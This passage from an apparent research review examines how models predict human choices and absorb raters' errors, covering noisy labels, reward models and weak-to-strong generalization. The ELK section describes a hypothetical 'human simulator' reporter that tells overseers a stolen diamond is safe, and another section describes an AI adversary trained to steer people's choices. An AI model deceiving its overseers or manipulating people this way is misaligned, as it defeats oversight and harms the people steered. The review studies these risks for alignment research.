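The two groups of participants differed most when one gamble was clearly better. One gamble dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some. In the laboratory, participants chose the dominating gamble 84% to 100% of the time on nearly all such problems. Online, the range was 62% to 97%.

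Thomas and colleagues explained more than half of the gap with a simple noise model, in which 27.6% of the online participants guessed and the others chose like the laboratory participants but with their log-odds multiplied by 0.62. Under the Boltzmann formula, that multiplication is the same as lowering β by 38%. If 95% of laboratory participants would choose the better gamble, the noise model predicts that 76% of online participants would. The share who guessed was estimated by fitting the model, and nobody observed who was guessing. But the result suggests that a flexible model can better predict what share of a group will choose each option by learning how careless the group is, without learning when a particular person will slip.

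Peterson and colleagues replicated their main results with 1,000 further problems and new participants, so the effect of context is unlikely to be due to chance in one sample. The exact gap between theories and networks is less likely to hold for other groups.

### Separating missed structure from chance

A theory can predict badly because it misses a pattern or because there is little pattern to find. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, separate the two cases by estimating the best prediction that is possible from the available information. If many people have faced exactly the same problem, the best prediction under squared error is simply their average answer to it. A table of these averages, tested on answers that didn't go into it, gives an estimate of the lowest achievable error. Completeness is then the share of the possible improvement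 that a theory delivers:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

They applied this to 179 students who had stated the lowest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The naive rule, which predicts that everyone states the lottery's average payoff, has a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory lowers the error to 67.38, and the table of averages lowers it to 65.58. The completeness of prospect theory is therefore (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58), or 95%. The completeness of expected utility is only 11%.

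Prospect theory leaves almost two thirds of the naive error, but a better formula using only the payoffs and probabilities could remove hardly any of what remains. This result applies to these 50 lotteries, which had only two possible outcomes each, and the theory might do worse on more complicated ones.

Made-up coin flips show the opposite pattern. Fudenberg and colleagues asked online workers to produce sequences of eight flips that would pass as random, then predicted the last flip from the first seven. Always giving heads a 50% chance has an error of 0.25. The better of two theories about how people misjudge randomness reduced the error to 0.2492, and the table of averages reduced it to 0.2441. The theory's completeness is therefore only 14%, meaning it achieved 14% of the table's improvement. But even the table reduced the error by only 2.4%. The last flip was close to unpredictable,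 and a far more capable model given the same seven flips could not have predicted it much better.

Simple two-player games fall in between. A model in which players reason a limited number of steps ahead captured about two thirds of the possible improvement on games where no option was always worse than another. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) later analyzed a larger dataset of over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games. It found that theories had missed structure here too, since a deep network predicted the decisions better than the leading theories did.

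The lowest achievable error depends on which inputs a model has. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the lottery participants into three types, based on their answers to five of the lotteries, the lowest achievable error on the other 45 fell from about 66 to 55. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from somewhat different sets of people and lotteries, but it suggests that about 15% of the seemingly irreducible error came from stable differences between people.

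It's hard to calculate completeness for a reward model because the table of averages needs many answers to each item, which most preference datasets lack. One alternative is to use the best available network as the benchmark, as Peterson and colleagues did for gambles. But that only gives a lower bound on how much is predictable, since a better network might predict more.

### When choices depend on earlier choices

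The table of averages also stops working when each choice depends on a long personal history, because hardly any two people share the same history. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) point out that a researcher who finds unexplained variation in such data can't tell whether people are acting randomly or the model lacks a mechanism. They used a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of past events, to look for missing mechanisms without guessing them in advance.

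Their 101 participants (34 with depression, 33 with bipolar disorder and 34 healthy) repeatedly pressed one of two buttons to earn chocolates or crackers. In each of twelve 40-second blocks, one button had an 8% to 25% chance of earning a snack, and the other had a 5% chance. Researchers call this kind of task a bandit, after the slot machine. For each press, the network received the person's previous choice and its result, and predicted the next choice.

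In all three groups, the network predicted the choices of people it hadn't been trained on better than every baseline did. It improved the average log-probability of their choices by 0.07 to 0.13 over the best baseline, a modest but statistically clear gain.

The data also contain a pattern that a standard model treats as noise. In Q-learning, a common model of learning from reward, a reward raises the value of the button that produced it, so the person should be more likely to press it again. But a reward made the healthy participants and those with depression about 11 percentage points less likely to repeat their choice. Basic Q-learning can't produce this pattern with any parameter settings, so it has to treat these switches as random. The recurrent network reproduced the pattern, as did a more flexible version of Q-learning that the researchers built for the comparison, though that version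 predicted choices less well than the network.

### Using the predictions to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether such a model was good enough to be used to steer people's choices. They trained a recurrent network to predict people's choices in an ordinary version of a task. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, to push the network's simulated choices toward a chosen behavior. Finally, they let the adversary set the rewards or the order of events for new human participants. The first two steps resemble training the reward model and the policy in RLHF.

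| Task | People behind the model | New participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose left or right for a reward | 484 | 157 | Chose the target side on 70% of trials |
| Press a key for common shapes, hold back for rare ones | 770 | 139 | Made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with random ordering |
| Invest money with a partner over ten rounds | 232 | 209 and 155 | The partner earned more, or the two earned more equal amounts, depending on the adversary's goal |

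In the first task, the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the 100 trials, and people saw only the rewards on the side they chose. So the adversary put rewards on the target side when the person was likely to pick it, and used up the other side's rewards when the person was likely to miss them. Some simulated people tended to return to the target side after an unrewarded try on the other side, so the adversary put a reward on the other side just after they had left it.

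How well the steering worked depended on having the right model of the person. An adversary trained against Q-learning got a Q-learner to choose the target side 73% of the time, but got the network trained on human data to do so only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on human data succeeded only 55% of the time against a Q-learner. These tests were simulations, but they suggest that an adversary trained against a generic model of learning would have exploited people much less effectively.

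In the key-pressing task, the adversary received no information about the individual's responses. It had only learned that people in general make more mistakes on the rare shapes later in the session, so it placed more of those shapes near the end. The extra 2.2 errors are an increase of about 23%, although the analysis included only people who made fewer than 32 errors.

In the investment task, each investment tripled in value, and the adversary, playing the partner, decided how much to return. When trained to maximize its own earnings, it returned generous amounts early on, then cut back sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When trained for fairness, it used the same kind of predictions to narrow the difference in earnings.

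The model of human choice can be small. Dezfouli and colleagues considered networks with only 3 to 10 memory cells. But the adversary was less successful with real people. In the first task, the simulated person chose the target side 76% of the time, compared with 70% for the human participants. This may be because the participants differed from the people whose choices trained the model, or because an adversary pushes people into unusual situations where the model has seen little data and predicts less reliably. The experiments show that learned patterns in human choice can be exploited, at least in short, artificial tasks, but they don't show that a system trained for approval would do this without being given that goal.

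### A language model trained on many experiments

The models above each handle one kind of task. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduces Centaur, a single model for many kinds. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, covering more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants. They then fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and the person's earlier choices.

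On participants it hadn't seen, Centaur beat specialized cognitive models in all but one of the experiments that had such a model for comparison. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, while the cognitive models assigned about 57% and Llama about 56%.

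Centaur also did better than Llama on tasks that were not in its training data, including a bandit with three options and a set of logic problems. A smaller version based on an 8-billion-parameter model did well on tasks close to its training data but generalized less robustly. This is some evidence that larger models are better at applying what they learn about people to unfamiliar tasks.

Even a generally capable model still needs data on how people choose, though. Boston University's *CDS Assistant Professor Joshua Peterson Merges AI and Behavioral Science* describes a 2025 paper which found that models such as GPT-4o predicted people would be more rational than they are. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But a model that treats people as rational would still misjudge many of their errors, however capable it is otherwise.

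Part of Centaur's lead over the cognitive models may come from recognizing what kind of person is choosing, rather than from a better account of how people choose in general. The cognitive models had to use one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur can pick up a person's habits from the earlier choices in its prompt.

A second problem, seen in Binz and colleagues' own case study, is that a large model's advantage may come from a simple pattern. People in the experiment chose between two products based on expert ratings, and the researchers compared models using a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters (lower is better). Centaur scored 72.5, while a rule suggested by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 181.7, which showed that the rule left something to explain. The researchers then examined the choices that only Centaur predicted well and saw that people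 were blending two rules of thumb, counting the positive ratings and trusting the best expert. A one-line formula for that blend, fitted to each participant, scored 71.7.

Predicting a person's next choice from their real history is also easier than simulating a whole session, where the model's own errors affect its later choices. Binz and colleagues ran such simulations for three types of experiment and got humanlike results, but these cover little of the 160-experiment dataset.

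*Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff, 2026) used language models to extract the reasons for risky choices from people's free-text explanations. The choices implied by those reasons matched the actual choices 95% of the time. The method requires the person's own explanation, so it isn't a forecast in the usual sense. The reasons varied more between problems than between people, which fits the finding from the gambles that people weigh payoffs differently in different problems.

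Good predictions don't show that a model has the right explanation. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (Hong, Fan and Wang, 2026), participants chose which of two customers to target with a promotion. Half of them never saw the probabilities of the possible sales totals, and working these out would have taken some effort. Models based on prospect theory still predicted choices well using those probabilities, although the participants were probably using simpler cues. Good predictions also can't settle what people want, which is a separate problem from how they choose.

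### Group averages and single choices

Most of the impressive results on gambles are for group averages, which are much easier to predict than individual choices. When Peterson and colleagues tuned their mixture model to individual participants, its mean squared error on new decisions was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory. The best networks have an error of around 0.01 on group shares. Even Centaur's 64% leaves a lot of uncertainty about what a particular person will do next.

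Average choice rates don't show how much of that uncertainty a better model could remove. Suppose 70% of choices on a problem go to gamble A. If each person picks A with a probability of 70%, the best possible guess about a single choice is wrong 30% of the time. But if 70% of people always pick A and the rest never do, a model that can recognize the person could be right every time. Only repeated choices from the same people can distinguish these two cases.

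## Do trained models pick up the errors and habits of their raters?

The models in the experiments on gambles and games were meant to predict people. An image classifier or a reward model is meant to predict the truth, and it learns people's mistakes only because their labels stand in for the truth. There is good evidence that such models learn errors that many raters share. They can also learn one person's habits if their input identifies that person, but in preference data this seems to improve predictions of which response a rater will choose only slightly.

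### Errors that many raters share

Testing whether a model learns human mistakes requires a dataset with both real mistakes and trusted answers. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) built one, CIFAR-10N, in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. Three Mechanical Turk workers labeled each of 50,000 small images with one of ten categories, such as deer, horse or truck. About 18% of their labels were wrong, and taking the majority label for each image cut this to 9%.

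The mistakes were somewhat concentrated on particular images. If they had been spread at random, all three workers would have been right on about 56% of images, but they were right on 60%. But all three gave the same wrong label to only about 0.5% of images.

For comparison, Wei and colleagues made synthetic errors with the same confusion rates. If workers called a tenth of the deer horses, the synthetic version relabeled a random tenth of the deer as horses. The two versions therefore have about the same number of each kind of mistake and differ in which images carry them. A standard network did much worse with the human mistakes:

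| Training labels | Share wrong | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker's label | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

With correct labels, the network reached 92.9% accuracy. At an error rate of 17%, the synthetic errors lowered its accuracy by about 2 points and the human errors by about 8. Random errors do little damage because most images that resemble a mislabeled deer still have the right label. When people mislabel a whole group of similar deer, the wrong labels are consistent, so the network learns them.

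Wei and colleagues tested whether human labeling errors depend on how an image looks by dividing the images in each category into five groups of visually similar images. The mix of wrong labels was nearly the same in every group when the errors were synthetic, but it differed between groups by far more than chance could explain when the errors were human.

Some training methods avoid most of the damage. DivideMix, which failed on some of Islam and colleagues' artificially degraded datasets, brought the gap between human and synthetic errors below half a point here. ELR did slightly better with the human errors than with the synthetic ones. The gap was also small (1.2 points for the standard network) on CIFAR-100N, a companion dataset with 100 categories. Some of the "errors" in that dataset are arguably correct. For example, workers tended to answer "man" for photographs of a man holding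 a flatfish, where the official label is "flatfish".

Wei and colleagues also report that networks memorized images more readily when trained on human labels, including images they got wrong. They counted an image as memorized if the network gave one category a probability above 95%. This measure doesn't distinguish between learning a wrong label by rote and learning a general pattern that produces it.

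Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, separated the two cases with a stricter definition:

memorization = P(network gives the label, if trained on that image) − P(network gives the label, if not trained on it)

They estimated these probabilities by training 1,500 networks, each without a random 30% of a test pool of images. To their surprise, low memorization scores were more common among the synthetic errors than among the human ones. A score can be low because both probabilities are low or because both are high. Networks often failed to learn a synthetic error at all, so both were low. With human errors, both were more often high, meaning that the network gave the workers' wrong answer to an image even when it had never seen that image's label.

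The network predicts raters' mistakes on new items, which is the kind of evidence needed to show that models learn their raters' errors. The mistakes it could predict tended to cluster among similar images. Raters labeled one tight group of deer "horse" and a group of airplanes "ship" and "bird". Lim and colleagues note that some of the deer look like moose, which don't fit any of the ten categories well, so not all of these are clear mistakes.

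Lim and colleagues then deliberately added wrong labels to test whether the clustering itself does harm. They compared tightly clustered errors with errors along the boundary between categories, where images are ambiguous to a network. When 35% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, accuracy was 4.5 to 9 percentage points lower with the clustered errors than with the boundary errors, depending on the training method.

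### Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often checks a model's answer automatically against a reference answer that a person wrote. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured the effect of errors in these references. They took 600 random examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in English with database queries, and found and corrected mistakes in 372 of them. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on each version. Training on the original examples gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy on a corrected test set than training on the corrected examples.

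Zhu and Kang's results show that real human errors do a lot of damage, but not that they do more damage than random ones, because the study had no version of BIRD with the same number of random errors. The study also measured how often the models were right, not whether they repeated the particular mistakes in the data.

Their experiments on mathematics compare two kinds of error, neither made by people. The reference answers were either wrong answers the model had produced before training or random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. Training on the model's own mistakes gave 8.5% to 10.0% lower accuracy than training on correct answers. Training on random numbers was worse, leaving the model 6.7% to 27.8% below where it started. So the CIFAR-10N result, that random errors do less harm, doesn't hold for all training.

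The model's response to its own mistakes is more worrying than its final score. It earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong references than from correct ones, because it already tended to give those answers. Training then made it more confident and less likely to try alternatives. The same could happen with a human mistake that a model already tends to make, such as a common misconception in its training text, but Zhu and Kang didn't test this.

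Earlier work reported that models learn nearly as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers in that dataset were correct, which made learning from errors look safer than it was.

### Recognizing individual raters

A rater's habits can show in writing as well as in judgments. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets in which crowdworkers wrote the examples. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions. MNLI is a natural language inference dataset like VariErr, but its workers wrote the second sentence of each pair.

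Geva and colleagues ran three experiments with BERT, a small language model from 2018. First, they added a worker identifier to each example and checked whether accuracy improved. Second, they trained the model to recognize the most prolific workers from the text alone, and scored it with F1, which is 1 for perfect recognition. Third, they tested the model on groups of workers whose examples it had never seen, and compared its accuracy there with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size.

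| Dataset | Accuracy without and with identity | Recognizing prolific workers (F1) | Change in accuracy on unseen groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% → 56.4% | 0.80 for the most prolific | −12 to −23 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% → 55.3% | 0.76 to 0.91 | −10 to +7 points |
| MNLI | 82.9% → 84.5% | Below 0.5 | −5 to +3 points |

The gain from adding annotator identity on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The drops on OpenBookQA are large, but the estimates are imprecise because each unseen group of annotators had written only about 45 to 130 questions.

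Geva and colleagues tested whether models score poorly on a new worker's questions only because those questions are harder. They moved 10% to 30% of a prolific worker's examples into the training data. Accuracy on that worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in the two question datasets, so the model had lacked information about how that person writes. Accuracy hardly changed in MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples and is less dominated by a few workers. These differences may make it harder for a model to benefit from learning one person's style.

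A question someone writes reveals much more about them than a choice between two responses does. So these results are most relevant to the first stage of RLHF, where people write good answers for the model to imitate.

The most thorough test for judgments is probably *Beyond Demographics* by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025). They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the United States rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's ratings, using the same kind of architecture as a reward model. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary identification number, or both.

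The rater's identification number improved predictions on all five tasks, and by much more than demographics did. Adding demographics to the number improved them almost no further. Models given the number also better predicted the distribution of ratings on texts that raters disagreed about. A model without it has to treat that disagreement largely as noise.

Neither kind of information helped with raters the model hadn't seen in training. A new rater's identification number couldn't help, because the model had learned nothing about it. But if the model had learned how age, for example, relates to judgments of politeness, knowing a new rater's age should have helped at least a little.

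Orlikowski and colleagues found that the model had mostly used demographics to identify individual raters. The gains came from raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test set. There was no consistent gain for raters who shared a profile with many others. They point out that a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues found the reverse, that demographics helped and identity hurt, so the result may depend on the dataset or on how the model takes in the information.

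The format seems to matter. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave models a rater embedding, a list of numbers learned for each rater. They also tried an embedding that summarizes the labels a rater gave to other items. The model weights the embedding according to the text, so a rater's sense of humor can matter for a joke but not for a plain statement.

Deng and colleagues' embeddings improved predictions on six of eight datasets, but didn't help with raters the model hadn't seen in training. For one of the language models they tested, the embeddings raised accuracy at predicting how individual raters labeled emotions from 63% to 70%. Adding the rater's identifier to the text instead lowered it to 61%. But adding the identifier did help both BERT in Geva and colleagues' experiments and the much larger Llama 3 8B, so it isn't clear that a model needs to be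 large to use a rater's identity.

### Rater habits in preference data

In preference data, a large part of what distinguishes raters may be how they use the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained one reward model on PRISM and then fitted a simple correction for each of 1,394 raters:

rater's score = slope × reward + offset

The offset captures how generous a rater is overall, and the slope captures how much the rater's scores change with quality as measured by the reward model. With few ratings per person, these estimates are unreliable, so the method pulls each one toward the average, more strongly when the data are noisier.

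On new ratings by the same people, the correction reduced the typical error from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale, and it reduced the error on the harm ratings in PluriHarms by a similar proportion. Part of the gain remained when Raj shuffled the reward scores, so that part came only from knowing whether a person tends to give high or low scores. Demographics were again a poor substitute. Of six traits, only gender was reliably related to the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

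Accuracy at predicting which of two responses a rater prefers stayed at 68.3% after the correction. This was almost guaranteed, because a generous rater adds the same number of points to both responses, and a positive slope scales the difference between them without reversing it. So these habits matter when a dataset pools scores from different people, but they can't help a reward model predict which response someone will choose.

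Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for personal differences that would change the choice. Their reward for rater u has a shared part and a personal part:

reward = e · (v + dᵤ)

Here e is an existing reward model's internal representation of the prompt and response, v is a set of weights that all raters share, and dᵤ is rater u's deviation from v. If raters have stable tastes or biases that e captures, removing dᵤ should make the predictions worse.

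Fitting separate weights for each rater made no measurable difference. On Community Alignment, a large multi-country preference dataset, it changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, and the result was the same for raters with more than 200 comparisons each. On PRISM, one rater's fitted weights predicted that rater's choices no better than another rater's weights did. Weights shared across raters beat the original reward model by about 3 points on Community Alignment and worked just as well for people who weren't in the training data.

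A null result like this could also mean that the method is too weak. To check, Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, giving two groups of raters opposite preferences. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find strong personal differences with as much data as PRISM has. It could still miss weak differences, or ones that the existing reward model doesn't represent. Even in a test with fully artificial raters, it matched only about half of the raters to their own preferences.

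*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It introduces a method that extracts readable features from preference data, and reports that learning separate weights for each rater on the subjective features did improve predictions on the same Community Alignment dataset. This may have worked because raters could differ only on features where tastes plausibly vary, which leaves fewer ways to fit noise. The best current guess is that personal differences in these datasets exist but are small compared with what raters share.

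A difference in tasks may explain why Orlikowski and colleagues got large gains from rater identity. Their raters scored single texts on a scale, so a rater's strictness or leniency affected every score. In a comparison, strictness cancels out. If much of what a model learns about a rater is strictness, as the VariErr results also suggest, then identity should help far more with predicting ratings than with predicting choices.

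Eldagla and colleagues also found a formatting error in the released code for LoRe, an earlier personalization method that appeared to predict about 98% of choices. The code stored the preferred response as plain text and the rejected one as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could tell them apart by punctuation. After the researchers fixed the format, accuracy fell to about 59%. The raters did not cause this pattern, but it shows how readily a model will use any regularity that predicts the label.

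### What a reward model can infer without rater identities

Standard reward models receive no information about who made each choice. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved that this can hide the cause of a disagreement. An even split between responses A and B could come from random choices, from two groups with fixed, opposing preferences, or from raters who have no preference but are forced by the form to choose. The anonymous data on that pair look the same in all three cases, however many raters there are.

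Repeated items separate the first two cases, and Saravanan and colleagues make the earlier crude estimate exact. If we code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then:

disagreement between raters − disagreement of raters with themselves = τ/2

where τ is the part of the variance that comes from stable differences between raters. Take the earlier example, in which two raters disagree on 30% of items but contradict themselves on 10% of repeats. Then τ is 0.4, while the total variance is 0.6, so two thirds of the disagreement is stable. The formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent apart from the rater's own tendency. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more stable than they are. Repeats also can't show who lacks a preference, which requires letting people say so.

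Without rater identities, a reward model can't distinguish one prolific rater's habit from a mild preference that everyone shares. If one person supplies a quarter of the labels and always picks the response with bullet points, while everyone else is indifferent, bullet points win 62.5% of the time. A reward model fitted with β = 1 adds about 0.5 points for them, just as it would if every rater leaned slightly that way.

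*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that no method can learn the average reward across different users from anonymous choices. Suppose 60% of raters value A 3 points more than B, and 40% value B 10 points more than A. On average, B is better by 2.2 points. But under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins about 57% of comparisons, because raters who already pick B nearly every time can't express a stronger preference by picking it more often. A reward model trained on these comparisons therefore scores A about 0.3 points higher.

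These limits apply to the choices alone, but real datasets often contain other clues about the rater. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) examined HelpSteer2, which has no rater identities, and used each rating's position in an item's list of ratings as a stand-in for the rater. Ratings in the first three positions were higher and varied less, while those in the next two showed larger gaps between the two responses. The positions don't correspond to particular people, and the differences may partly reflect which items received extra ratings. Still, the differences show that data without rater identities can contain information about how the ratings were produced.

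The prompt may be a better clue. In many datasets, people rate responses to prompts they wrote themselves, and a reward model reads the prompt before it scores the response. If a model as small as BERT can recognize prolific workers from the questions they write, a much more capable reward model might learn that a certain style of prompt tends to come with a certain taste or blind spot. It could then predict some rater-specific errors without being given rater IDs. But Geva and colleagues' workers wrote exam-style questions in large batches, and a few casual messages to a chatbot would give a model much less information.

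## Does a stronger model copy its supervisor's errors or see past them?

Training on a rater's labels rewards a model for predicting them, including the mistaken ones. But a model that already knows a lot about the world may learn the truth more easily than the mistakes. A more capable model could therefore copy more of the rater's errors or fewer, and some experiments support each prediction. The result depends largely on how easily the model can predict the errors.

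### Why a better model might copy more

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. To train the reporter, people watch the camera's videos and write down what they believe the answers are.

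Two kinds of reporter would do well on this training data. A direct translator turns the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. They differ when the video would mislead the person. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake and the video looks normal, the direct translator reports the theft, and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

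Every predictable mistake in the training labels favors the human simulator over the direct translator, because only the simulator predicts the wrong label. Suppose raters make predictable mistakes on 3% of yes-or-no questions. A direct translator that allows for a 3% error rate, but can't tell where the errors fall, has an average loss of 0.19 bits per label. A human simulator that predicts every error has a loss of zero, so its advantage is about 190 bits over 1,000 labels and 19,000 bits over 100,000. The direct translator may start with an advantage if the truth is simpler to represent, but that advantage is fixed, while the simulator's grows with the data.

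Christiano, Cotra and Xu similarly argue that a learner that needs only 10,000 labels to arrive at the honest reporter can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They are fairly optimistic about achieving this rate, for example by penalizing only answers that people are confident are wrong. They worry more that even perfect labels would not favor the honest reporter, because both reporters fit them equally well.

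The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal to break the tie by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The proposal fails in the worst case because a human simulator can vary its answers without making them more truthful, by using the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among the possibilities a person would consider.

The human simulator argument is about where training ends up if there is plenty of data and the model can predict the errors. Real training uses limited data and often stops early, so it also matters which kind of answer a model learns first.

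### Why a better model might copy less

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the main reason to expect a stronger model to see past its supervisor's errors. A model that can write complicated code has probably also learned to tell whether code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of the model's existing concepts is the right one, rather than teach the task, and labels that are correct 70% of the time may be enough for that. Learning the supervisor's specific errors would take additional training.

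The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, tested this idea by letting small models stand in for human raters. They used base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. First they fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels. Then they fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's predictions for new items, mistakes included. Finally, they fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do, which they called the ceiling. Their measure of success is:

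performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 50% of the gap. A student that perfectly copies its supervisor also scores 60%, so it recovers none of the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
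| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the models are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modeling for ChatGPT | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. But the reward modeling result is hard to interpret because its "correct" labels were human comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models. A student would therefore score higher by reproducing the raters' shared errors than by avoiding them.

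The students also copied some mistakes. Their agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of items.

Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students did. This was surprising because larger models have more capacity to imitate, and the training rewarded imitation. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of other, smaller models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited.

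Each question in the language datasets had two possible answers, so a student that didn't repeat the supervisor's mistake was automatically right. The finding therefore means that larger students were more accurate on the mislabeled items, which we would expect if they had learned more of the answers in pretraining. This is good evidence that prior knowledge can outweigh the labels, but it doesn't show that a larger model would be worse at predicting the supervisor's mistakes if that were its task.

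Longer training made students copy more of their supervisors' errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first, then started to fall well before it had seen all the training data once. Since it hadn't seen any example twice, it couldn't have been getting worse by memorizing individual labels, so it was probably learning a general pattern in the supervisor's errors. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on reward modeling, but identifying that peak requires correct labels. Even when a larger student copies fewer errors than a smaller one, it can still copy more of them as training goes on.

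Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method relies on the student being right when it disagrees with the supervisor. It presumably wouldn't correct a mistake that both make, and it might entrench it.

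### Labels of equal accuracy with different errors

An appendix to the same paper comes closest to testing whether predictable errors do more harm than random ones. Burns and colleagues kept label accuracy fixed and changed only which items were mislabeled.

The first set of experiments used simple linear classifiers. The researchers ran the questions from SciQ, a science dataset, through a medium-sized language model and recorded the model's internal features. They trained each supervisor on 10,000 items, using only the first k features, and then had it label another 13,000. The students could use all the features, so a student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the features the supervisor didn't have.

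Students trained on these labels improved very little on their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors on far more items than the supervisors got right, so they had learned the supervisors' errors. Agreement stayed somewhat below 100%, probably because the data were finite and training included a mild penalty on large weights.

The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct ones, flipping enough at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. The students were now far more accurate than the labels they were trained on. Nothing in the features predicted which labels were wrong, so the errors largely cancelled out.

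The last version mixed the two types of error. A supervisor with 300 features labeled the items, and the researchers flipped some of its labels at random. The students were about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. They removed the added noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes. We would expect a capable learner to do the same with a rater who makes occasional slips and also has a stable bias.

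A second set of experiments used language models and ordinary fine-tuning. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak supervisor. One set had errors on random items. Another had errors on the longest prompts, so every label above a certain prompt length was wrong and the rest were correct. Other sets had errors on the shortest prompts, on the items a strong model was least sure about, or on those where it was most confidently correct.

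Student performance varied greatly between these sets. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. With a real weak supervisor's errors, they often improved at first and learned the errors later. They learned errors on the longest prompts much faster.

The long-prompt case is like a simple human simulator. To fit those labels, a model has to work out the right answer and then reverse it whenever the prompt is long. Knowing the right answer doesn't keep the model from learning these errors, because the rule for when to make them is so simple. A rater's bias toward confident wording may be similar, since a language model can easily detect it. But real raters don't err every time a response sounds confident, so their errors should be harder to learn than this artificial rule.

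In the final experiment, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's label as someone's opinion and asked what the model thought. The average gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Even with the confidence term, it fell from about 80% to about 5%, although a few tasks still showed real gains. Human feedback data can closely resemble this setup when a prompt reveals what the rater already believes.

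### Which errors survive in theory

Later theoretical work similarly suggests that students can remove errors that come from a supervisor's noisy or limited training data, but tend to keep errors that come from a bias or from something the supervisor can't represent.

One result helps explain why errors that are easy to imitate are so damaging. For problems where the answer is a number, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends an earlier proof that, under certain assumptions:

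student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

If the student can reproduce every label, the disagreement and the guaranteed improvement are both zero. The assumptions matter because a student can also disagree with its supervisor by making new mistakes.

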